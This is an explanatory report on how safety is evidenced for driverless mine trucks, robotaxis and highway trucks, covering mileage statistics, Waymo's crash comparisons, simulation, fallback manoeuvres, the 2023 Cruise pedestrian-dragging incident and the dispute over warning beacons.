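New sites often begin with a few trucks. In July 2026, the Chinese company EACON started running six converted trucks without safety drivers at a gold mine in Western Australia. The trucks work only the day shift while the local team prepares for night shifts, according to EACON Mining Technology's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026). Like Aurora's staged expansion, this limited start gives the operator time to find problems in easier conditions.

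According to OpenAutonomy, Caterpillar claims that its fleet of more than 550 driverless trucks covered 90 million miles without a lost-time injury, meaning one that keeps a worker off the job. If accurate, this is substantial evidence that the system works in the mines where Caterpillar's customers use it.

But the claim comes from the manufacturer, and it leaves out less serious injuries and near misses. Such a figure would not have included the two operators in Western Australia, even though a truck nearly ran one of them over. There is also little independent research. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), a doctoral thesis from Curtin University, appeared 12 years after Komatsu's system came to market and describes itself as the first evaluation of its kind.

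A fair comparison would need injury rates from similar mines with drivers. Conventional haulage is dangerous. In the United States, powered haulage caused 13 of the 33 mining deaths in 2025 (39%), but only 426 of the 4,792 non-fatal injuries (9%), according to federal mine safety agency figures in KGUN 9's *U.S. Department of Labor reports fatality at Morenci mine*. These figures also cover locomotives, loaders and other machines, so they don't give a death rate for haul trucks, but they suggest that total injury counts are a poor guide to the risk of death.

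Taking the driver out of a haul truck protects the driver, but people outside the truck may be in more danger. On 24 July 2026, a light vehicle and a manned haul truck collided at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) reports that the light vehicle's passenger died and its driver went to hospital, while the truck driver was unhurt. The cause is still under investigation. A driverless truck would have prevented the death only if the mine had kept the two vehicles apart or the truck had stopped in time.

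### Where separation weakens

Keeping people and machines apart is harder underground. Satellite signals don't reach the tunnels, so machines need another way to work out their position. A tunnel may be too narrow for a loader to steer around a person, and workers may need the same tunnel to reach their jobs or escape from a fire. The simplest solution is to close off a section with barriers and stop the machines whenever someone crosses a barrier, but then no one can work in that section while the machines are running.

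Many underground loaders are only semi-autonomous. An operator may fill the bucket by remote control and then let the machine drive itself to the dumping point. If a loader makes 60 trips in a shift and changes mode twice on each trip, it changes mode 120 times, and after any of these changes a worker might misjudge who or what is controlling the machine. A mine that lets people and driverless machines share a tunnel has to rely more on tracking and on sensors that can detect a person on foot.

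Kodiak's driverless trucks haul sand on private industrial roads to oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin, a large oilfield in Texas and New Mexico. Private ownership makes it easier to choose the routes, set speed limits and warn regular users about the trucks. But workers and suppliers from many companies visit the well sites, and they are harder to control than the staff of one mine.

Tracking units are much less useful when some vehicles don't have them. If 200 vehicles use a road each day and 95% carry a unit, the supervisory system can't track the other 10. Those 10 can't be identified in advance, so the truck has to be able to detect and avoid every vehicle with its own sensors. ISO considers many provisions of its mining standard suitable for other autonomous machines on worksites, but an operator on a shared road also needs the kind of evidence about perception and driving that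 Aurora needs for a public highway.

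## What miles driven and simulation can prove

Before Waymo sends its cars into a new city or back into bad weather, it needs evidence for the third premise of the safety argument, that harm inside the operating domain is rare enough. The simplest evidence is a long distance driven without harm, and a short calculation shows how strongly that record supports the premise.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet causes some kind of harm at an average rate of r events per mile. If the events are independent and the rate stays constant, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn equals −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3. A fleet with no events in n miles can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its true rate is no higher than:

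3 / n

If a fleet drives 3 million miles without an injury, its operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above one injury per million miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The record doesn't show that the fleet is harmless, because a fleet that injured someone every 3 million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of the same record.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to deaths. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

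The death rate has hardly changed since, although it rose and fell in between. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which requires 273 million miles. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99, which requires 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates 1.12 for the first six months, which requires 268 million miles.

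All these distances apply only if nobody dies. At the 2025 rate, a fleet with one death needs about 431 million miles to support the same claim, and a fleet with two needs about 572 million.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Companies usually want to claim that their vehicles are safer than human drivers, but a small difference is hard to distinguish from luck. At RAND's fatality rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about 54 deaths in 5 billion miles, and a fleet that was 20% safer would be expected to cause about 43. Chance makes a count vary by roughly its square root, which is 6.6 for 43 deaths. The gap of 11 deaths is only just large enough to pass a test at 95% confidence, so the safer fleet would fail the test about half the time by chance.

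Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance that would give the fleet an 80% chance of passing. If H is the human death rate and A is the improvement, the distance is:

n = (1 − A) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (A² × H)

The figure 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.842 from the 80% chance of passing. The required distance is 11 billion miles for a 20% improvement but 215 billion for a 5% improvement, because the formula divides by the square of the improvement.

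*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like this one use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters little for a fleet with 43 deaths but a great deal for a very safe fleet with two or three. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 80% below the 2025 human rate. It would average 1.3 deaths in 572 million miles. Using exact Poisson probabilities, it would have an 87% chance of no more than two deaths, which is few enough to show that it is safer than human drivers. A big commercial fleet can therefore drive far enough to prove a large improvement.

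The human rate also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock treated it as fixed to keep their estimates low, but it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A company that spends ten years collecting miles has to compare its record with human driving over the same ten years.

### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo already has enough miles to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. Waymo's Safety Impact data page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The page is the source of Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, which the company announced in September and was still publishing in November.

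| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are derived from Waymo's percentages and its figures for crashes avoided. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in the comparison. The highest figure, 95%, is the least certain because it is based on three crashes.

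Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. The data can therefore help check Koopman and Widen's concern that automated vehicles might protect their passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected. On these figures, people outside the cars have benefited too, although the data do not separate out children or particular neighbourhoods.

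The improvement is smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA, and notes that a type that falls faster than the total becomes a smaller share of crashes. Conversely, rear-end crashes can become a larger share even while their rate falls, if the total falls faster.

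### Who has checked the comparison

Waymo's own staff did the analysis, using crashes from reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order. They publish the report numbers, the mileage and the human-driver data so that others can repeat the calculation. Peer-reviewed papers describe the methods and give results up to 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since updated the results itself.

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, analysed Waymo's data covering nearly 100 million miles and found 91% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025). His work is a useful check on the arithmetic, but because the data came from Waymo, he could not test whether they were complete.

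Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers generally. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so the age of ordinary cars explains very little of the difference.

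Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes has stayed high as its mileage has grown. Waymo reported 92% at about 170 million miles, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives 94% at 220 million. The second figure does not independently confirm the first, because it includes the earlier miles.

Nobody can make the same comparison for most other operators. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that the federal reports show how many crashes a company had but not how far its vehicles drove or in what conditions. Crash counts without mileage can hide a falling crash rate. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

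### What is known about deaths

Waymo does not compare fatal crashes separately on its data page. It counts deaths under "serious injury or worse" and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance that the rule of three requires at the 2025 death rate, but the rule applies only to a fleet involved in no deaths. Even then, the national rate would be a poor comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's figures cover city streets. Waymo has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes and says it will use them when it has enough miles.

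That may not take long if the cars are as safe as the injury data suggest. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace it would pass 572 million miles around the end of 2027, or sooner if the fleet grows as planned.

Until then, a company can argue that fewer serious injuries should mean fewer deaths. This is plausible because many serious injuries and deaths have the same causes, such as high speed and drunk driving. But software could have a rare fault that hardly affects the injury total but is nearly always fatal when it occurs. Three serious crashes can't show whether such a fault exists.

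### Driverless trucks

There is far less evidence for highway trucks. Aurora had reported about 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026. Even if nobody died, that distance is only enough to rule out a death rate above 1,200 per 100 million miles, roughly 1,100 times the US average for all vehicles.

If Aurora reaches its target of 200 trucks and each drives 500 miles a day, the fleet will cover 36.5 million miles a year and need about seven and a half years to reach 273 million miles without a death. Based on RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which it would drive in 39 days. A fair comparison would use human-driven heavy trucks on the same highways, since a loaded truck does more damage in a crash than a car.

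Driverless mine trucks have driven further. If Caterpillar is right that its trucks have gone 90 million miles without a lost-time injury, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3.3 such injuries per 100 million miles. Showing whether they are safer than trucks with drivers would still require a comparison with similar mines that use drivers.

### Choosing the human benchmark

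A careless choice of benchmark could create an apparent safety improvement or hide a real one. Crashes recorded by US police involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so if Waymo counted crashes for human drivers but vehicles for its own fleet, human drivers would look almost twice as safe as they are. Waymo therefore counts vehicles in both cases.

Human crash rates also vary greatly between cities. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. To calculate these rates, the company uses state crash records for passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Human drivers crash more often late at night, but the company can't adjust for time of day because the state mileage data are annual averages.

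San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected at the human rate, so an error in the city's human benchmark would affect the overall result. If the true benchmark there were half of Waymo's estimate, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to roughly 75%, which is still a large improvement.

Under-reporting is harder to correct for. Drivers do not report every crash to the police, whereas companies have to report even minor contact. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, and raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The estimate may not fit every city, but no plausible error in it would eliminate the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

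Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably favours human drivers. But if Waymo can't obtain the police report for a crash in time, it marks the case as "unknown" and does not count it as serious, which could make its record look better. Three missed cases would double its total to six and reduce the improvement from 95% to 90%.

Some of Waymo's cars are empty between rides, so there are fewer people on board to injure. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer, although the figure counts airbag deployments in any vehicle involved in the crash.

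The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and two other vehicles collide while avoiding it, the crash does not count. Waymo excludes these crashes because police data also omit untouched vehicles. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it could miss a kind of harm that driverless cars cause more often than people do.

In June 2025, Waymo also removed the comparison of all police-reported crashes from its main page, because California police records leave out many crashes that damage only property (Waymo, 2025). The figures are still available to download. The reason is sound, but the change made a less flattering measure less visible. At 7.1 million miles, Waymo had found 55% fewer police-reported crashes, compared with 80% fewer injury crashes.

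### New software and new cities

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software, and its record combines all the versions it has used without a driver. Researchers often pool data this way to study the average effect of a technology such as automatic emergency braking, but an operator about to release new software has to know whether that version is safe.

Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a new software version is more dangerous than earlier ones. A version that drives 4 million miles a week covers 24 million miles in six weeks. At Waymo's past rate, it would average 0.27 serious-injury crashes over that distance. If it were three times as dangerous, it would average 0.8, and there would be a 45% chance that it had none.

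Even a change in the recorded rate is difficult to interpret. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) at Waymo reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles after the first 7.14 million miles. Waymo's data page now lists 0.67. Waymo has since added cities and, in October 2024, began to include injuries of unknown severity, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean the cars have become worse.

A new city starts with little evidence of its own. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which its data page shows as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have only 1.9 over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles for Waymo's rate, well above the human benchmark of 0.22. Injury crashes overall are much more common, and they do show an improvement in Atlanta, where Waymo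 had about seven compared with the 56 expected of human drivers.

No amount of driving on snow-free city streets can show that a car is safe on freeways or in snow. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with no appreciable snowfall. A safety case for Denver in winter therefore can't rely on the 95% figure unless it explains why the figure should also hold on icy streets.

### Violations without a crash

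Dangerous driving does not appear in the crash record if, by luck, no crash results. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways, it called them an "imminent hazard". The Los Angeles Times reported that three cars had entered a closed, active construction zone on Route 101. On another freeway, a Waymo car reportedly did not obey a police vehicle holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

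These incidents added nothing to the injury count, and illegally passing a school bus doesn't add to it either unless someone gets hurt. Yet entering a work zone is evidence of risk even when the workers are out of the way. If a car that enters a zone has a 1% chance of hitting someone, a fleet that does so 20 times has an 82% chance of hitting no one (0.99²⁰).

Crash data can still show that such violations have not yet made the cars less safe than human drivers overall. But that record is partly luck, and the data can't show whether it will continue in a fleet ten times larger, so an operator has to count the violations as well.

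### Evidence before the first driverless release

Waymo built up its large record by putting its cars into service. By September 2020, it had driven just over 20 million miles in self-driving mode, nearly all with a trained person on board and only 74,000 without a driver (Waymo, 2020). Even with no deaths, 20 million miles would have ruled out only a death rate above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

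Kalra and Paddock foresaw this problem and concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". They recommended other kinds of testing, followed by pilot services and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. Waymo tested on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation.

When a trained operator takes over, engineers simulate what the car would have done otherwise, including whether it would have hit anything. Without this step, the software would look safer than it is, because a careful operator prevents crashes it would have had. Engineers can also replay recordings of old drives to test new software over many miles before it drives on the road.

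Waymo similarly used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like Aurora's Dallas–Houston reconstructions, this test is limited to crashes that human drivers caused.

On a closed track, engineers can stage a near-collision with a dummy or a soft target and repeat it as often as they like. If the car avoids a dummy child in all 300 runs, the rule of three puts its chance of failure in that test at no more than 1%, with 95% confidence. To turn this into a crash rate, engineers also need to know how often children run out in front of the car, which they have to measure on the road. The staged runs must also resemble real encounters, but a dummy on a rail moves more predictably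 than a child.

### Near misses and other proxy measures

Developers use proxy measures, which are counts of common events that are related to rarer ones such as crashes. The common events include near misses, hard braking and driving too close to other vehicles. A monthly count of four crashes has a sampling error of about 50% (1/√4), while a count of 400 near misses has an error of about 5%. Developers can therefore use near misses to tell much sooner whether a new version of the driving system is better or worse.

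It is hard to know how many near misses correspond to one crash. If human drivers have one crash for every 100 near misses, that ratio might not apply to software, which may react faster once it sees a hazard but fail to see some hazards. A car that never detects a cyclist also can't log a near miss with him, though someone may find it later on the video. And if engineers tune the software to brake more gently, hard-braking events may fall without any reduction in risk.

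Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing road testing. They found shortcomings or missing steps in every method and concluded that none could fully replace tests on real roads. Their worked example was emergency braking, which is much simpler than driving a taxi. Proxy measures are most convincing when an operator has checked them against the crashes its own vehicles later had. An operator can do this for minor injuries but hardly for deaths.

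### Combining earlier evidence with new miles

Bayesian methods let an operator start with an estimate based on earlier evidence and revise it as the vehicles drive. In a simple version, the operator treats the earlier evidence as if it were a crashes in b miles. After x crashes in n new miles, the revised estimate of the crash rate is:

(a + x) / (b + n)

Suppose a fleet with Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles enters a snowy city and has four injury crashes in its first 2 million miles there. If the operator counts its old record as worth 20 million miles of driving in snow, that record contributes 13.4 crashes, and the revised rate is 0.79 per million miles. If it counts the old record as worth only 1 million miles, the revised rate is 1.56, almost twice as high.

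The method is useful because it requires the operator to state how much the old evidence should count. Ignoring 271 million miles of driving would be unreasonable, but an operator that gives them too much weight will react slowly to signs of trouble in a new city. Insurers have the same problem when they price a new risk. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies one of their methods to driverless vehicles, balancing a fleet's existing record against its experience in a new domain.

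Simulation results can also be part of the earlier evidence. An operator should decide how much weight to give them before it sees the new crash data, or it may be tempted to choose whatever weight gives an acceptable answer. A reviewer can then check whether the conclusion would hold if the simulation counted for half as much.

### What makes a simulation credible

A simulation is credible if it has correctly predicted results its builders did not already know. Engineers can begin by running the same manoeuvre in the simulator and on a track. If the simulated car stops in 20 metres on wet asphalt and the real one needs 26, the simulator will produce too few collisions, and they will be too mild. Engineers also have to compare what the simulated and real sensors detect, since a simulator that gives the software the exact position of every pedestrian doesn't test whether the software can find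 them.

Simulated road users must also behave realistically. In a simple replay, the vehicle behind follows its recorded path even if the new software brakes earlier, so the simulator may show a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. If engineers program the other drivers to react perfectly, the simulator misses crashes that would happen on the road. Real drivers' behaviour lies between these extremes and varies from person to person, which makes it hard to model.

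The most demanding test is to predict a fleet's crash rate before a release and then compare it with the actual rate. Waymo says its crash record helps validate its safety process in this way. A company can detect a fairly small error in its predictions from 183 injury crashes, but it could miss an error of a factor of two if it has only three serious ones to compare against.

Running a simulator for longer does not correct its mistakes. Suppose the real rate is 150 crashes per billion miles, but a third of them come from hazards that the simulator leaves out. A billion simulated miles will give a rate of about 100, with a sampling error of about 10%. Ten billion miles will reduce the sampling error to about 3%, but the estimated rate will still be a third too low.

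Engineers can test known hazards far more efficiently in simulation than by driving. If a child runs out in front of a car once every 100,000 miles, a fleet would have to drive a billion miles to encounter this 10,000 times. Engineers can simulate 10,000 versions, with different speeds, distances and parked cars. If the car hits the child in 20 of them, the estimated rate is one such collision per 50 million miles.

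Operators can't use simulation to estimate the risk from a hazard that nobody has thought of, because they have no scene to simulate and don't know how often the hazard occurs. Replayed drives may include surprises, but only those that a car has already met. Real driving can expose new hazards, but a fleet that has driven 271 million miles has less than a 3% chance of having met one that occurs once in 10 billion miles. If real hazards roughly follow the heavy-tailed distribution that Koopman describes, many this rare have yet to appear.

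## What the vehicle does when it cannot continue

For hazards that no test has revealed, operators rely on the fourth premise, that the vehicle recognises when it cannot handle a situation and reaches a safe state. This premise holds only if the vehicle detects the difficulty in time and stops somewhere safe.

### Fallback and minimal risk condition

A vehicle needs a *fallback*, a response for when it can no longer drive normally because something has broken or it has left its ODD. During testing, a person can provide the fallback. Torc's *Innovating Safety and Efficiency* (2021), a safety report by Daimler Truck's self-driving subsidiary, describes a trained test driver who sits behind the wheel and takes over if the ADS fails. A driverless truck has to provide its own fallback.

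The fallback is meant to bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*. Aurora defines this as the end state of a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is meant to bring the truck to a "reasonably low risk end state" before the problem causes dangerous behaviour. "Minimal" therefore means the lowest risk the vehicle can reach from where it is, which may still be high if, for example, it is on a bridge with no shoulder.

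Engineers can choose among several responses:

| Response | What the vehicle does | Example of a suitable case | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded mode | Keeps driving, but more slowly or with fewer manoeuvres | Rain shortens the range of the sensors | Conditions get worse before the vehicle can leave the road |
| Pull-over | Drives out of the traffic and then stops | A tyre bursts, but steering and brakes work | The vehicle has to keep driving with a fault or a wrong picture of its surroundings |
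| Stop in lane | Brakes steadily to a halt where it is | The vehicle loses the sensors it needs to change lanes | Traffic from behind hits it |
| Emergency stop | Brakes as hard as it can at once | A person is directly in front of the vehicle | The driver behind has almost no time to react |

A vehicle in a degraded mode is still moving, so it has not reached a minimal risk condition. Pulling over usually leaves the vehicle in a safer place than stopping in its lane, but it is harder, because the software has to find a gap in traffic and steer to the roadside just after something has gone wrong.

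### From detection to recovery

Aurora's trucks constantly check their own hardware and software. When a check fails, the fault management system assesses how serious the failure is and selects a response that engineers have set in advance. After a tyre blowout, for example, the truck should detect the damaged tyre, check the rest of the system and pull over when it is safe.

The truck then needs enough working equipment to carry out the manoeuvre. Aurora duplicates steering, braking, power management, energy storage, communication and computing, and states that the backups are very unlikely to fail together for the same reason. That low risk of shared failure matters more than the number of backups. Suppose each braking channel fails on 1 trip in 10,000. If two failed independently, both would fail on 1 trip in 100 million. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both, such as water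 in a shared connector, the truck will lose both on about 1 trip in a million, a hundred times as often.

If the fault clears before the truck reaches its stopping place, the truck continues on its route. Once it has stopped on a shoulder, flashing amber lights warn approaching drivers. If the fault clears after that, the truck may set off again only with a remote specialist's permission, which reduces the danger of a sudden restart beside someone who has walked up to it.

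Health checks are good at finding broken parts but much less useful when every part works and the software misreads the scene. To detect these misreadings, developers have to look for indirect signs, such as conflicting readings from two sensors about whether the lane is clear, or other road users repeatedly moving in ways the software did not predict. If the software assigns high confidence to a wrong interpretation, there may be no such sign, in which case the fallback never begins.

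### Known inability and confident error

An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. All its figures are invented. A vehicle meets one difficult situation every 10,000 miles and recognises 99% of them. When it recognises one, it stops, and the stop leads to harm 1 time in 5,000. When it fails to recognise one, it drives on, and harm follows 1 time in 10. The chance of harm per difficult situation is:

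0.01 × 1/10 + 0.99 × 1/5,000 = 0.001 + 0.000198 = 0.001198

With one difficult situation every 10,000 miles, harm occurs about once in 8.3 million miles. About 83% of it comes from the 1% of situations that the vehicle doesn't recognise. The developer could try to improve either part:

| Change | Average distance between harmful events |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3 million miles |
| Make stops ten times safer | 9.8 million miles |
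| Raise recognition from 99% to 99.9% | 33 million miles |

Fallback therefore protects far better when the vehicle detects that it can't continue than when it wrongly treats the situation as safe. Better brakes and wider shoulders make little difference if the vehicle doesn't detect a reason to stop.

The result depends on unrecognised situations being very dangerous. If general caution, such as a lower speed, reduced the chance of harm in such a situation from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, harm would occur once in about 34 million miles, and only a third of it would come from unrecognised situations. Better recognition gives almost the same gain. Caution may be easier to achieve in a city than on a highway, where driving much more slowly than the traffic is itself dangerous.

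### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove forward with her trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent found that the software correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the first impact, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The Nissan was in the next lane, one car length ahead, and Exponent concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident.

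The serious errors came afterwards. According to Carrier Management (2024), the car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit the woman. She fell, and most of her body, apart from her legs, was outside the lidar's view. The left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. It could then have stayed there.

But the software classified the frontal impact as a side collision and responded by pulling over. It had also misjudged the car's position and did not recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car moved forward about 20 feet at 7.7 mph to reach the roadside, dragging the woman. She survived with severe injuries.

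The car had followed the usual fallback sequence. It detected a collision, chose a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk and carried it out. The manoeuvre was the wrong one because it was based on two pieces of incorrect information. Duplicate brakes would not have helped, and a second computer running the same software on the same sensor data would probably have made the same mistake. The illustrative calculation leaves out this kind of failure because it assumes that any vehicle that detects a problem also responds suitably.

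There was one strong reason to keep the car still. The software had been tracking a pedestrian just before the impact and then lost track of her. A person who disappears next to a car that has just hit something may be underneath it.

Suppose that staying in the lane after a collision carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a second serious crash, while moving would seriously injure anyone under the car. If the two harms are equally bad, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. The chance may well be that low after a light scrape from another car, but it was much higher after the impact in San Francisco.

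Cruise filed a recall on 7 November covering software on 950 vehicles. According to the description recorded by NHTSA, the collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. That description agrees with Exponent's main finding, but it came from Cruise, which had also hired Exponent.

### What Cruise told the regulators

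Cruise got into further trouble over how it reported the collision. The car sent its first useful video three minutes after the impact, and the 14-second clip ended before the dragging, according to The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was*. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only about the impact and the stop.

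Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. The firm found that Cruise staff had played, or tried to play, in meetings with officials a video that included the dragging. Transmission problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and the staff did not mention it, as ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* explains. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, however, claimed that the video Cruise played did not show the dragging, according to Luu's summary of the review.

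The law firm Quinn Emanuel said the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) points out that Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, were both clients of the firm, and that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' own. The report is useful evidence about what happened inside Cruise, but it can't establish what General Motors knew.

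The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the collision. The chief executive, the chief product officer and the vice president of communications all left. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

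A software update could correct how the vehicle chose between pulling over and staying still, but it could not restore regulators' confidence in what Cruise told them. A safety case depends on that confidence because outsiders rarely see the evidence themselves.

Aurora has designed a more cautious response to collisions. After an impact, the truck alerts a remote specialist, and once it has stopped completely it immobilises itself so that it can't move again and endanger anyone nearby. This rule would have kept the Cruise car still after its first halt. The rule works only if the truck detects the impact, which may be difficult when a 36-tonne vehicle hits something as light as a person. It also doesn't prevent movement between the impact and the first complete stop.

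### Stopped trucks on highways

Cruise's car should have stayed in its lane, but on a highway, a traffic lane is often the worst place to stop. At 65 mph, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds who brakes hard on a dry road needs roughly 345 feet to stop, so one who notices a stationary truck 300 feet ahead must swerve to avoid hitting it.

In the earlier calculation, if stopping on a highway led to harm 1 time in 500 instead of 1 in 5,000, harm would occur about once in 3.4 million miles, and two-thirds of it would come from the stops. A truck developer therefore has more to gain than a robotaxi company from choosing good places to stop.

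Aurora's trucks head for "preferred pullover" locations on frontage roads just off the highway, if they can reach one, rather than stop on the shoulder of a busy freeway. Stopping there reduces the chance of a collision, keeps the truck out of other drivers' way and makes it easier for a crew to recover. The truck's duplicate steering and brakes make this possible, because without a working backup it might have to stop at once.

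The disadvantage is that the truck drives for longer with a fault. If the next location is three miles away and the truck slows to 45 mph, it takes four minutes to get there. That is reasonable if one of two power supplies has failed, but a poor choice if the truck can no longer determine which lane it is in. Aurora's safety case has to show that the software can distinguish such cases.

### Warning triangles and beacons

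A driverless truck that stops on a highway also has nobody to set out warnings for other drivers. US rules require a truck driver to put out three warning triangles or a set of flares within 10 minutes of stopping on a highway or its shoulder. Two triangles go about 10 and 100 feet from the truck towards approaching traffic, and the third goes 100 feet away in the other direction. Near a curve or the crest of a hill, the driver has to place a triangle 100 to 500 feet away, towards whatever blocks the view.

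Aurora and Waymo asked in 2023 for permission to use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, refused in December 2024. According to *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for an Exemption* (2024), the companies had not shown an equal level of safety and had left the design of the beacons too vague for an industry-wide exemption.

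The companies had submitted two experiments. In one, sponsored by Waymo, 48 people drove on a test track and came upon a stopped truck. In daylight after a curve, all 12 drivers detected and recognised the truck when it was marked with triangles, but only 9 of 12 did when it was marked with beacons. FMCSA called this significantly worse, but the groups were small. If both devices worked equally well, all three misses would fall in the beacon group by chance about 11% of the time. The result is a reason to run a larger test, but it does not show that beacons are worse.

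Aurora observed more than 7,000 vehicles passing a parked truck on a Texas highway. Slightly more drivers reacted to beacons than to triangles overall, but fewer reacted to beacons in five of the eight combinations of road layout and daylight or darkness. Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, so it is unclear whether drivers reacted to the warning or simply to the truck.

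The main argument for warning triangles is that they can be placed well behind the truck. A triangle 100 feet behind a truck with a 53-foot trailer is more than 150 feet closer to approaching traffic than a beacon on the cab. At 65 mph, drivers cover that distance in about 1.6 seconds. If the triangle is 500 feet behind the truck, around a bend, they reach it more than five seconds before they reach the truck. A beacon doesn't help drivers who can't yet see the cab. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, raised the problem of curves and hills in its objection, reported in Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026).

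Beacons can start flashing as soon as the truck stops, whereas a driver may take 10 minutes to put out triangles. Wind can also knock triangles over. For trucks with drivers, beacons would remove the need to walk along a highway in the dark.

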